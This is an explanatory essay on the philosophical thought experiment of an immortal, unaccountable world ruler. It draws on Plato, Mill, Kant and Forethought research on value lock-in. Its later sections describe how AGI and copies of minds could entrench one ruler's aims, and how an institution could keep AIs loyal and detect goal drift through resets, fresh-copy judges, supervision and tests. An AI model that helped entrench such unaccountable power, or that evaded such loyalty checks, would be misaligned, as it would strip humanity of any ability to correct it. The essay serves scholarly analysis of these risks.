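# Rule by one immortal, unaccountable person: lasting control of the future and the question of moral motivation

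## What the thought experiment of one undying ruler assumes

Rule by one immortal, unaccountable person is a thought experiment in moral and political philosophy in which one person gains secure control of the whole world, never dies of old age and answers to nobody. Philosophers, and researchers who study the very long-run future, use it to ask how much would depend on a single mind, in particular whether this ruler would find out what is good and whether finding out would change what he did. Plato already asked whether a wise king would govern better than anyone else, but the ruler who never dies comes mostly from recent writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at it. Either might make very long lives possible, along with armies and officials that never disobey.

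Much of the recent discussion comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, treats a single all-powerful dictator as the extreme case of a wider danger, in which far fewer people hold power than do today. In this report, "the sole ruler" means that dictator.

### What each stipulation takes away

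The thought experiment assumes that one person rules alone, that he has no natural lifespan, that nobody can remove or punish him, and that he can carry out any plan that physics and the available resources allow. No real government has met all four conditions, which together remove many of the usual reasons governments change.

The thought experiment assumes that one person rules the whole world, so no foreign country can threaten the regime. *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, begins its review of past sources of instability with foreign intervention. Hitler meant his Reich to last a thousand years, but it lasted twelve because Germany lost a war. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the conquistadors and their native allies brought it down. Foreign countries can also unsettle a regime without invading. The paper cites the economist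 Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere.

Natural death matters because it brings succession, and the next leader may want something different. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. However, Anders Sandberg estimated, in an analysis still unpublished when Finnveden and his co-authors wrote, that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged. The two claims are compatible because most dictators fall before old age reaches them. Ending ageing would greatly extend a ruler's time in power only if nobody could depose them, so the thought experiment needs its other stipulations as well as immortality.

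Living rulers have at least thought about it. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025 an open microphone caught Xi Jinping telling Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un that people could soon live to 150, and Putin talking of continuous organ transplants as a way to immortality, according to Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025). (The same report points out that ageing affects the whole body, so a supply of new livers is unlikely to be enough.)

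An unaccountable ruler faces no elections, courts or coups, and he also doesn't have to give reasons for his decisions. MacAskill argues in the Forethought essay that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against objections. A dictator need never encounter an opposing view unless he wants to. The assumption that he is unaccountable therefore protects a bad ruler but also handicaps a good one, because a ruler whose enemies can't overthrow him doesn't have to listen to them.

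The remaining threat to a ruler's control is incompetence. Past rulers lost control through droughts, bad forecasts and blunders, and sometimes because an invention changed the people under them, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. A ruler with very capable AI would make fewer mistakes, and once there was nothing important left to invent, inventions would no longer threaten his control. The thought experiment stipulates this so that if the ruler's world goes badly, the cause lies in what he wanted or failed to understand, rather than in events such as a bad harvest. The stipulation covers only how well he carries out his plans, because granting him moral knowledge as well would assume the answer.

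These assumptions don't determine what sort of person the ruler is. MacAskill suspects that the people most likely to become global dictators are worse than average, but that is a prediction about who wins power, not an assumption of the thought experiment.

### Five questions that are easy to confuse

"Would the sole ruler do good?" sounds like one question. It contains at least five:

1. Do the ruler's aims persist, or do they drift over the centuries?
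2. Does he ask what is good, as opposed to how to get what he already wants?
3. If he asks, does he find out?
4. If he finds out, is he moved by the answer?
5. If he is moved, does he act?

Some people stop at each of these points. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse observe in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and want advice on how to put it into practice, not on whether it is mistaken. Someone else may sincerely ask whether his outlook is mistaken and get the wrong answer. Another person knows he should visit his mother and feels bad about not going, but still stays at home.

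Even if the ruler is more likely than not to take each step, he may be unlikely to take them all. Suppose, for illustration, that he has a 70 percent chance of asking what is good, and then a 70 percent chance of taking each later step if he has taken the ones before it. The chance that he asks, finds out, cares and acts is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent.

Persistence differs from the other four because it can help or harm. Lasting cruelty is a disaster, but good intentions that lasted might be the best thing that ever happened. Persistence also doesn't have to mean a closed mind. MacAskill includes values that contain a method for their own revision among those that might last, so a ruler could steadily want, for a million years, to learn that he was wrong.

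### Lock-in and path-dependence

Researchers use the term *lock-in* for the point at which the long-run future stops being open, but they have had trouble defining it. Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, applied it to cases where key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that such a definition depends on whose abilities one has in mind. A sole ruler, for example, could quickly change a future that nearly everybody else on Earth finds impossible to change.

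The Forethought paper's own definition of lock-in uses probability rather than ability. A feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, leaving "a much smaller set of possibilities that have non-trivial probabilities". These probabilities are roughly those that an extremely well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours, though even that observer could not predict the weather. Human extinction counts as lock-in on this definition.

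*Global value lock-in* occurs when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much narrower range than before, and it becomes very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that range. With a sole ruler, the range narrows on the day he takes control, because he is the only powerful actor left. People disagree about whether he would then be unlikely to adopt different values. The people who proposed the definition admit that it does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to a new argument.

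MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of, but he prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*. Path-dependence is the dependence of later outcomes on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. It is persistent, in his sense, when the effects can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifetime, and he cares about effects that also make a predictable difference to how good the future is. He avoids "lock-in" because it suggests a state with no way out. In some of the cases he most wants to capture, the people in power could change their views and remake society but never do, and this distinction bears directly on the case of a sole ruler.

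If one of two generals in a last civil war wins because of a week's good weather, and the next million years follow from his temperament, the outcome is path-dependent whether or not he could have changed his mind. MacAskill thinks a global dictatorship would clearly be a persistently path-dependent event, because a dictator may well want to entrench himself and because long reflection becomes less likely when nobody can demand it. He does not claim that it would certainly lead to one particular future, since the dictator might cede power or reflect on his values at length.

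### Wanting what is good

The questions about asking, finding out and being moved all use terms from moral philosophy, the most important being *de re* ("of the thing itself") and *de dicto* ("of what is said"). MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series written partly with Moorhouse, illustrates them with a man called Bob who says he wants to speak to the manager. If the manager is Bob's friend, and Bob has no interest in talking to any other manager, he wants to see the manager *de re*. If Bob has a complaint and wants to see whoever holds the job, he wants to see the manager *de dicto*, and he has a reason to find out who that is if he doesn't know.

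Motivation to do good divides in the same way. A ruler wants to do good *de re* if he wants a particular thing that happens to be good, such as ending hunger, and would carry on as before if he learned that something else mattered more. A ruler wants to do good *de dicto* if he wants to do whatever is in fact best. He might also end hunger, but only because he believes that is best, so he would change course if he learned he was mistaken, and he has a reason to check. Many academic philosophers dislike the idea of *de dicto* motivation, since a person who helps a friend because helping is "what is best", and not for the friend's sake, seems to make a fetish of morality. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this objection but respond that reaching a very good future could require some people with this motivation, because if the target is narrow, hitting it would be a coincidence unless enough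 people were explicitly trying to.

Finding out what is good means different things on different views of what there is to find. Take a man who reads his sister's diary. According to *moral realism* some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or thinks, so his act may be wrong even if he, his sister and all their neighbours see no harm in it. According to *subjectivism* what is good depends on somebody's preferences. In the simplest version, one outcome is better than another for you just if you prefer it; in more careful versions, what counts is what an idealised version of you would prefer. (Some philosophers classify subjectivism as a weak kind of realism, which makes the literature confusing.)

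If subjectivists took "good" to mean "what the ruler prefers", the ruler could hardly go wrong. MacAskill avoids this problem by taking the standpoint of whoever is asking. Where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, a subjectivist can refer to the preferences they themselves would have after an ideal process of reflection, and can worry that the ruler will not share them.

The next question is whether a ruler who has learned what is good would be moved to do it. Suppose a woman says that she ought to give money to charity, but gives nothing. *Motivational internalism* is the view that a moral judgement necessarily carries some motivation, so either she feels some pull towards giving that other desires outweigh, or she doesn't really believe what she says. *Externalism* denies this necessary connection, so she may believe it completely and not care. If internalism is true, the ruler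 would have at least some motivation to do good, whereas externalism allows that the ruler might have none.

How much it matters who the ruler is depends partly on *moral convergence*, the idea that people with different starting values would reach the same moral view after enough reflection. This is a much bolder claim than that better evidence could resolve a dispute over legal euthanasia between people who disagree only about its likely consequences. If people would converge, and on the correct view, it would matter little who became sole ruler, provided that he reflected and cared about the result. If they would not, different rulers would produce different futures even if each thought hard and honestly. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that convergence would go far enough.

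A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want after knowing more, thinking better and reflecting at length. (Writers on AI often say CEV, for "coherent extrapolated volition".) It can differ greatly from what the person wants now. In Forethought's example, you want to buy your partner a birthday present, but you strongly suspect that after countless years of earnest ethical reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over anybody else. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people would reject advice from their reflective selves to spend the money differently, or would find those selves alien. So a ruler might have an admirable extrapolated volition and never consult it.

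### Why the size of the target matters

The ruler's moral curiosity matters only if the best futures are so hard to reach that well-meaning people miss them unless they aim at them. If peace, wealth and ordinary freedom were enough for a very good future, a sole ruler of average decency would probably bring one about, or at least not prevent it. His *de dicto* motivation would not matter, and the only worries would be cruelty and neglect.

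That premise is the thesis of Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill. They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future (the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go) a value of 1, and call a future *mostly-great* if it scores at least 0.5, which makes it at least as good as a coin flip between the two. They argue that few futures score that high unless people make serious efforts to promote what is best, because value may behave like a product of many factors, such as how many people live, what their wellbeing consists in and how society treats digital minds, so that one bad factor ruins the total. In their toy model, which multiplies five independent factors each drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, the average future scores about 0.03, and even a future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034. The main reason for doubt is that this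 is hard to believe, as they concede. It implies that a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction is better than the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful, perhaps including one in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely on a restored Earth and beyond. Someone who finds that absurd can hold that value has a fairly low upper limit, which such a world nearly reaches. Moorhouse and MacAskill find serious problems with such views, but in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* Moorhouse allowed that they are "not totally doomed", and warned against picturing a future as barren because it is worth only a tiny fraction of the best one.

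The doubt has some force, but it concerns how much good a decent, incurious ruler would forgo. A cruel ruler would still be dangerous even if the doubt is correct.

Some people accept that the ruler would have to aim at what is good, and expect him to do so. If powerful people, under good conditions, generally came to see what is good and wanted to bring it about, a global dictator would have a fair chance of doing the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that "a surprising number of readers" of their early drafts took this view. They give no count, and people who comment on drafts about moral convergence are hardly representative of humanity, so this shows only that some people hold the view. A similar hope appears in the online discussion of *Alignment to Evil*. One commenter objected that more power almost always seems to make people worse in practice. The reply was that a permanent dictator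 would have "lifetimes or aeons to learn", and that arguments with his superintelligent AI might slowly widen the circle of those he cared about, so long as he was not "totally unwilling".

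## Plato's philosopher-ruler and Mill's good despot

Since at least the fourth century BC, philosophers have argued about rulers whom nobody can punish. Plato and John Stuart Mill together gave many of the reasons to hope that such a ruler would do good, and many of the reasons to doubt it.

### The Ring of Gyges

In Book II of Plato's *The Republic*, Plato's brother Glaucon sets out a common opinion about justice, though he says he doesn't share it. On this view, the best thing for anyone is to wrong others and get away with it, and the worst is to be wronged and unable to hit back. Most people can't get away with wronging others, so they agree to laws that protect them from being wronged themselves. A man strong enough to refuse this agreement would be mad to accept it.

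Glaucon tests this with the story of Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia. After an earthquake, Gyges climbs down into a chasm, finds a corpse inside a hollow bronze horse and takes a gold ring from its finger. He discovers that turning the setting inwards makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon predicts that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would end up behaving the same way, taking what they liked from the market and killing or freeing whomever they pleased.

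Gyges still has a reputation to keep up whenever he is visible. Glaucon thinks reputation spoils the test, because a man may behave well to be well thought of. He therefore asks Socrates to imagine a just man whom everybody believes to be unjust, and whom they whip, rack and finally impale. If that man stays just to the end, he must care about justice itself. The sole ruler is also a fairly clean test of motive, because praise and blame don't affect what he can do, although he may still enjoy being loved.

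Glaucon's only evidence for his prediction is the remark that "no man can be imagined to be of such an iron nature" as to resist. His brother Adeimantus argues on the same side but makes exceptions for anyone with a divinely inspired hatred of injustice and anyone who "has attained knowledge of the truth". Plato's ideal ruler is a person of the second kind.

### Rulers who have seen the good

Socrates claims in *The Republic* that cities will have no rest from evil until philosophers rule them, partly because he thinks a true philosopher has no motive for injustice. In Book VI he compares desire to a stream that weakens when its water is drawn off into another channel. A person who wants truth above everything has little appetite left for money or feasting, and someone who contemplates all time and all existence doesn't fear death. Socrates adds that people come to resemble what they admire,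 so those who study an orderly and divine reality become orderly themselves.

His other reason concerns how people come to know the good. In Book VII of *The Republic* he describes prisoners, chained in a cave since childhood, who take the shadows on its wall for real things. If someone frees a prisoner and drags him into the daylight, the light hurts his eyes. At first he can look only at shadows and reflections, and he can't look at the sun until the end. The sun stands for the Form of the Good, the cause of everything right and good. Socrates concludes that the whole soul has to turn, because people can already see but face the wrong way. Teachers don't put knowledge into people as if putting sight into blind eyes.

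On this account, a person sees the good clearly only after years in which their desires have changed along with their beliefs, so nobody first learns what is good and then wonders whether to care about it. This is a much stronger claim than internalism, on which moral judgment brings only some motivation.

Plato thinks a good ruler needs more than intelligence. Socrates says that clever, wicked people do more harm the more sharply they see, and that the most gifted minds turn out the worst if they are badly educated. In the thought experiment, the sole ruler is highly competent, but his desires are left open, so by Plato's standards he would be extremely dangerous if untrained.

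Knowt's *Book VII Summary*, a set of student notes, lists the stages after childhood schooling as two or three years of physical training, ten of mathematics, five of dialectic (argument by question and answer) and fifteen of practical politics. An immortal ruler could easily spare these thirty-odd years. But in Plato's allegory of the cave, the freed prisoner would rather go back to the shadows. The founders of Plato's city make the best minds climb out, whereas nobody can stop a sole ruler from turning back.

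Even philosophers who have seen the good need some compulsion to govern, because their knowledge at first moves them only to keep contemplating it. Socrates argues that their city educated them to rule, so they owe it a turn at governing, whereas philosophers who educated themselves in some other city owe nothing. Glaucon agrees that they will serve, since they are just people and the demand is just. A sole ruler who taught himself philosophy after taking power would owe no such debt, and he might come to know the good and then neglect everyone else for an age while he thought about it. One could reply that anyone who really knew the good would want it for other people too, but Socrates doesn't rely on that here.

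Socrates regards this reluctance as a qualification for office. He thinks the best-governed state is the one whose rulers least want to rule, because people who love office fight their rivals for it, and people with nothing good in their own lives go into government to find it there. A sole ruler has no rivals, so only the second worry applies to him. Plato's rulers also serve in turn and then go back to philosophy, a better life than ruling, while the sole ruler stays in power forever unless he chooses to step down.

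### The tyrant's soul

Plato describes the opposite character in Book IX of *The Republic*. Socrates thinks everyone has lawless desires that come out in dreams, and that in most people law and reason restrain them. In the tyrannical man, one master passion takes over and drives out whatever shame he has left, until he does while awake what he once did only in his sleep. Power makes him more jealous, faithless and friendless, and "the longer he lives the more of a tyrant he becomes". If that is true of the sole ruler, his immortality would be disastrous because he would keep getting worse.

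Much of this portrait, however, depends on fear. Socrates imagines a man with fifty slaves who sleeps soundly because the whole city would come to his aid. If a god carried him, his family and his slaves off into the wilderness, he would be terrified, and would start flattering the slaves and promising them freedom. A tyrant lives like that all the time. The sole ruler doesn't, because nobody can harm him, so he has no need to flatter or suspect anyone. Plato's claim that indulged desires multiply doesn't depend on fear, so it still applies. But Plato is describing a man who was tyrannical before he had power, so we can learn little from his account about what power would do to a decent person. Answering that question depends partly on experiments and the record of real autocrats.

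Book IX also contains Plato's answer to the story of Gyges' ring. Socrates declares that the most just man is the happiest and the most unjust the most miserable, "whether seen or unseen by gods and men". If Socrates is right, even a selfish ruler who learns this has a reason to be just. But the misery Socrates describes is largely fear, friendlessness and want, and a ruler with nothing to fear and all the world's wealth would escape much of it.

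### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill attacks what he calls a common saying, that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. He grants the despot good intentions and asks what else such a ruler would need.

Mill argues that the despot would need to be all-seeing, knowing in detail how every branch of the administration worked in every district and supervising it all within a twenty-four-hour day. Otherwise he would have to choose a great many honest and able officials, and the few he could trust to supervise them. Mill doubts that anyone who understood the job would take it, except as a temporary escape from something intolerable. This objection depends entirely on human limits, so it does not apply in the thought experiment. Mill anticipates this and says that his argument does not need the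 objection.

Mill next objects that even if the ruler managed everything superbly, his subjects would become passive. Few people think hard about questions they cannot influence. Some would still study science, officials would learn the maxims of their trade, and families would run their own households. But most people would understand public affairs only as well as someone who has never held a tool understands carpentry. Their sympathies would also shrink, because a person with nothing to do for his country stops caring about it.

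This objection applies even if the ruler knows everything, because the more he knows, the less reason anybody else has to think. It depends on Mill's view that the improvement of the people themselves is the principal element of good government. Someone who thinks only happiness matters might be content with a world of cheerful, passive subjects. The subjects' approval wouldn't reassure Mill either. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects that people under a dictator with advanced AI would probably endorse the regime, because the dictator would have had them designed to. Mill's definition of a good despotism already includes consent, since it describes people's minds as "formed by, and consenting to, this abdication of their own energies".

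A ruler who agreed with Mill could try to undo the damage by allowing a free press, local self-government and elected councils. People would then form their own opinions, and eventually a majority would oppose him on something. If he gave way, he would be a constitutional king whom nobody could remove. If he silenced them, he would be an ordinary despot. If he did neither, Mill expects a lasting conflict with his people that could end only in his defeat. So a despot who allows free criticism has begun to give up absolute power, or will soon lose it.

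The last part of this fails against the sole ruler, because his subjects can't defeat him. He can let them complain indefinitely and still do as he likes. Immanuel Kant praised Frederick the Great for a similar policy, thinking that only Frederick dared to tell his subjects to argue as much as they liked, so long as they obeyed (Zhao 2025, *Kant on the Political Obligation of Philosophers*). But Mill's point about passivity applies here too. If criticism never changes anything, people stop putting effort into it, and the ruler hears only idle complaint. To get useful criticism, he must let it change his decisions fairly often, and to that extent he shares power, even if he keeps a veto.

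Mill also argues that in an advanced country a good despotism is worse than a bad one, because it saps the people's energy. He says the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius. This argument assumes that a worse ruler succeeds the mild one. An immortal ruler has no successor, so people would face a worse ruler only if the ruler himself changed, and by then rebellion would be useless even if they still had the spirit for it.

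Mill did excuse a temporary dictator who used his whole power to remove the obstacles to freedom, as he thought Solon had in Athens. He also defended despotism over peoples he called barbarians, provided the aim was to improve them. That defence is alarming here, since a ruler with thousands of years of experience could easily come to see the rest of humanity as barbarians in need of improvement.

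### Learning by being contradicted

A ruler without opponents may also fail to learn. Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argues that human judgement deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes. This takes discussion as well as experience, because people have to work out what the experience means. We may rely on an opinion if others have had every chance to refute it and have failed, but not if we have stopped them from trying. Mill observes that absolute princes are used to unlimited deference and usually feel completely confident about nearly everything. MacAskill's point about dictators and opposing views is more cautious, since it leaves room for a dictator who seeks out such views.

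Mill's hardest case in *On Liberty* is the philosopher and emperor Marcus Aurelius, who ruled what Mill calls "the whole civilised world". Mill considers him as just, gentle and open-minded as any ruler has been. Yet Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians out of a sense of duty, because he thought belief in the old gods held society together. The case is good evidence that a wise and well-meaning ruler can do serious wrong, but weaker evidence that being contradicted would have prevented it, since Marcus knew that the Christians disagreed with him and he found their story incredible.

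In his *Secret Article for Perpetual Peace* (1796), Kant writes that nobody should wish for philosopher-kings, because "the possession of power inevitably corrupts the untrammeled judgment of reason". He hardly argues for "inevitably", but he illustrates the temptation with a lawyer, whose emblem is the scales of right and the sword of justice. When the scale won't sink the way the lawyer wants, he throws the sword in. A sole ruler has more force than anyone else and can settle any dispute with it, and so has less need to weigh reasons.

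Kant's remedy is for rulers to let philosophers speak openly and learn from them in secret, since asking subjects for instruction would be humiliating. Some scholars treat the article as a joke, but Zhao reads it as the start of a gradual surrender of power. Rulers first let philosophers speak, then let everybody speak, because a special privilege for philosophers would reveal that the government needed help. Eventually they carry out whatever public discussion concludes. Zhao gives them selfish reasons to begin, since good advice on war helps a state survive and secrecy protects their authority. Neither applies to the sole ruler, who has no wars to lose and no authority to protect. He would have to act from duty, after recognising the limits of his own reason, which power makes harder to see if Kant is right.

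### Unlimited time and knowledge

Two of Mill's four grounds for free discussion concern error. A silenced opinion may be true, or it may contain a part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Both grounds could still apply to a ruler who knew every ordinary fact and had forever to think. Complete moral knowledge would remove them, but the thought experiment doesn't give him that. He might, for example, know exactly what a pig feels and still be wrong about how much it matters.

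Mill's other two grounds would apply even to a ruler who was right about everything. He argues that an opinion nobody contests becomes a prejudice, held without understanding the reasons for it, and that it eventually loses its meaning and stops affecting what people do. His example is the Christians of his day, who sincerely believed that the poor are blessed but lived much as their neighbours did, while the early Christians, surrounded by enemies, lived by their creed. The comparison is not very strong, because only committed people are likely to join a persecuted sect. But if Mill is right, a ruler could begin with excellent principles and slowly stop acting on them, while still repeating them after ten thousand years.

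Mill thinks students need to hear opposing arguments in every subject except mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. In morals and politics, he thinks, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering whatever seems to favour its rivals. Plato gives his rulers ten years of mathematics because he thinks it turns the mind towards the same reality in which they will find the good. If ethics is enough like geometry, a ruler might work it out alone. I put more weight on Mill's view because even Plato follows the mathematics with five years of dialectic, which takes at least two people.

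The ruler could arrange for someone to argue against him. Mill says that where an important truth has no opponents, people should imagine some and supply them with the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. He considers this second best, because a person needs to hear the arguments from someone who believes them. A superintelligent adviser might argue the opposing side very well, but only for as long as the ruler let it. If he had also designed his subjects to agree with him, there would be nobody else to argue against him.

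An immortal ruler who sincerely wanted opposition and protected it would, unlike any parliament so far, have time to hear every objection. Extra time may not help a ruler who suppresses opposition. In *On Liberty*, Mill calls it "idle sentimentality" to suppose that truth always defeats persecution. He writes that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and that the authorities put it down each time. In his view, the advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a time when nobody manages to suppress it, but such a time may never come under a sole ruler with secure control.

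Moral progress may also depend on new people. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and suggests that the same may be true of morality. If so, a ruler who lived for a million years, or about forty thousand generations, might still hold the moral opinions of the first generation.

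## Stalin with copies of himself: how one ruler's aims could last

Stalin died in 1953, and within a few years his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, was dismantling part of his system. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, or trained an AGI that closely imitated his personality. Stalin could then have lived on indefinitely and copied himself until everyone in the Politburo, the police and the army was another Stalin. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

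The copies would solve the problem of succession, which Caplan considers the great problem of totalitarian rule. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises his argument that totalitarian regimes ended either because foreign armies defeated them or because a new leader relaxed the system, as Khrushchev did. In a post for Econlib (2005), Caplan argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if it finds reliable successors, but while freer countries exist it has to expose those successors to demoralising foreign influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. He concluded that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the succession problem, and that the great political danger is movement towards world government. A sole ruler with copies of himself would have both reliable successors and no rival countries.

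The idea of a government of copies predates MacAskill's example. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) wrote about emulations, software models accurate enough to behave as a particular person's brain would. A government could save one emulation whose loyalty it had tested, and fill its army, police and civil service with billions of copies that all thought alike. It would soon replace each copy with a new one started from the same saved version, so experience would have no time to change the copies' opinions. There might be one such copy for each other resident. Shulman noted that a government could use this method to enforce a liberal constitution as well as a permanent tyranny.

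### Living longer is not enough

Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged. One reader of *Forever Leaders*, a short post on the online forum LessWrong, replied that the spread of reigns matters more than the average. A cure for ageing would not have helped the Lebanese leader Bachir Gemayel, whose enemies assassinated him within weeks of his election, but it would probably have helped Stalin, who died in power at 74.

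The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that immortality guarantees neither a takeover nor stable values. On takeovers, he points out that until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. The thought experiment assumes the ruler has already taken over, so only Hanson's argument about values applies here. Firms, cities and nations outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change greatly, and people change their values within a single lifetime. Even software "rots", although the code itself doesn't age, because the systems around it change until somebody has to rewrite it. Ten thousand years of experience could change Stalin's values too.

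He might also argue himself out of his opinions. A commenter on Overcoming Bias gave the example of someone who thinks murder is wrong but killing for one's country is right. If he thinks about it long enough, he will either give up one of the two beliefs or find a principle that explains the difference. The commenter expected a global hegemon to go through something similar, so a long life would not be enough to preserve a ruler's present aims.

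### A Politburo of Stalins

Each copy of Stalin would start with all of his values, but this may set the copies against one another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out in the Forethought paper that human goals are partly about oneself. If Stalin wants to be in charge, each copy will want to be in charge itself, and only one of them can be. The real Stalin had around a million people killed between 1936 and 1938 while he purged his party of opposition, so his copies would be dangerous to one another.

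Shulman's earlier paper has a partial answer. He describes a *superorganism*, a group of related emulations that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, and he thinks some people already hold views that would suit them to joining one. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not being strictly the same person. Someone who agrees might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy saved last night as no worse than forgetting an evening out. So a ruler would do better to fill the police with copies of someone more self-sacrificing than he is, though he would then depend on his tests of that person's loyalty.

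Hanson doubted that even this would work. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argued that people can share all their values and still coordinate badly. For example, two generals who want exactly the same victory can both send their troops to the same bridge. The parts of a large system also adapt to different local conditions, so their values may drift apart, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. If the ruler prevents drift by using only fresh copies of one mind, innovation suffers. What many specialists have learned may be hard to merge back into the original, and the best all-round copy may be much worse at each job than the best specialist.

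These inefficiencies could ruin a ruler who had competitors, but a sole ruler can survive them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant power could use slow and wasteful methods to keep its AI loyal, because it could stop everyone else from using faster ones. Hanson's objections are therefore stronger against a Stalin who is still fighting for control of the world than against one who already has it.

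### Storing what the ruler wanted

The main proposal in the Forethought paper relies on AGI that pursues whatever goal its founders give it, so it doesn't need a copy of the ruler in every office. MacAskill explains how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent with such AGI. It would build an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it, and would have all military and police robots obey the constitution and consult this AGI when in doubt. It would keep copies of the AGI in many places, and from time to time would load the original and check that later versions, which had kept learning, still had the same goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court. A sole ruler could use his own wishes as the constitution.

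A stored mind could preserve the ruler's wishes in more detail than any written law. The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world, but nobody can ask them about dilemmas that new technology has created, and they didn't write down enough for us to work out what they would think. If emulation turns out to be possible, the ruler could store his own mind, which could answer such questions. If not, an AGI could discuss difficult cases with him at length and keep a huge amount of data about him from which to predict what he would have thought.

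The stored mind would be a very long string of ones and zeros, and hardware faults occasionally flip one of them. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose each copy of a given digit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks, and that the flips are independent. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two have flipped, a chance of about three in a million. With five copies, at least three must flip, a chance of about one in a hundred million. Each check also corrects the copies in the minority, so mistakes don't build up.

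The chance of an error falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, so very long storage is practical. More sophisticated codes are better still. According to the noisy-channel theorem, they can make the chance of error as small as you like while lengthening a sufficiently long message by only a fixed multiple. A computer can protect its calculations in a similar way, by carrying out each part several times on different hardware and passing on the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps then takes on the order of *w* log *w* steps, which is manageable even when *w* is huge.

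All of this assumes that errors happen independently. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution also needs copies in many parts of the Earth, and eventually on other planets. It also has to replace any it loses. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

### Checking for drift

Even a perfectly stored AGI may not stay loyal, because it has to keep learning about the world it runs, and what it learns may change what it wants. Designers might manage to keep its goals separate from the rest of its thinking, so that learning didn't change them. But human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, and an AGI's may be too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore ask how an institution could stay loyal even if the individual AIs in it sometimes didn't.

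The basic method in the Forethought paper is to give the most authority to the systems that have changed least. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original mind and tells it only what it needs to know to judge. Because the presentation might sway the verdict, the institution can start several copies, give each the arguments in a different order, and let them discuss the case. It frequently resets AIs that do routine work to a well-tested state. An AI that must spend years on one problem, such as a research engineer, is supervised by copies of itself that spend much less time on the problem and must approve each new design. Supervisors can also test an AI in simulated crises and try to read its goals directly from its internal computations.

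It isn't always clear what counts as drift. Suppose Stalin ordered the institution to defend the working class, and two thousand years later robots do all the work. An AI that has studied the question and reached a surprising answer may have become disloyal, or it may just understand the situation better than the original did. The three authors suggest some warning signs. One is that the new view plainly contradicts what the original clearly said. Another is that the original, given a short and fair summary of the new view, is confident that the view breaks a rule the original never wanted broken. A third is that the judges' verdict depends on something they themselves consider irrelevant, like the order in which they heard the arguments.

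If no clear answer emerges, a sufficiently cautious institution could choose a safe second-best policy and avoid the question from then on. It could halt philosophy and, in the extreme case, also technology and social change. Even an incoherent set of values could last this way, because nobody would work out that it was incoherent.

Wolf Tivy, in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), argues that this plan is impossible. A *singleton* is a single agent that controls everything in its domain, and Tivy thinks no mind or state can stay unified enough to remain a singleton. He argues that people and governments hold together mostly while they are struggling against something external. Any large power also needs armies, industries and spy agencies, which have conflicting interests even if they share ultimate values. Without an outside enemy to make them cooperate, these factions compete for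 power and sometimes go to war. Tivy thinks even a superintelligent dictator would either become less effective as the system adapted to evade him, or internalize so much of the conflict that his own mind would lose its unity.

Resets would remove much of this problem. An army develops interests of its own partly because its officers spend their careers in it, but an officer who was reset every evening would not have a career. The divided states Tivy cites were all made up of human beings, whom no government could reset. Departments might still compete for scarce resources, but a central interpreter that they all wanted to obey could settle such disputes.

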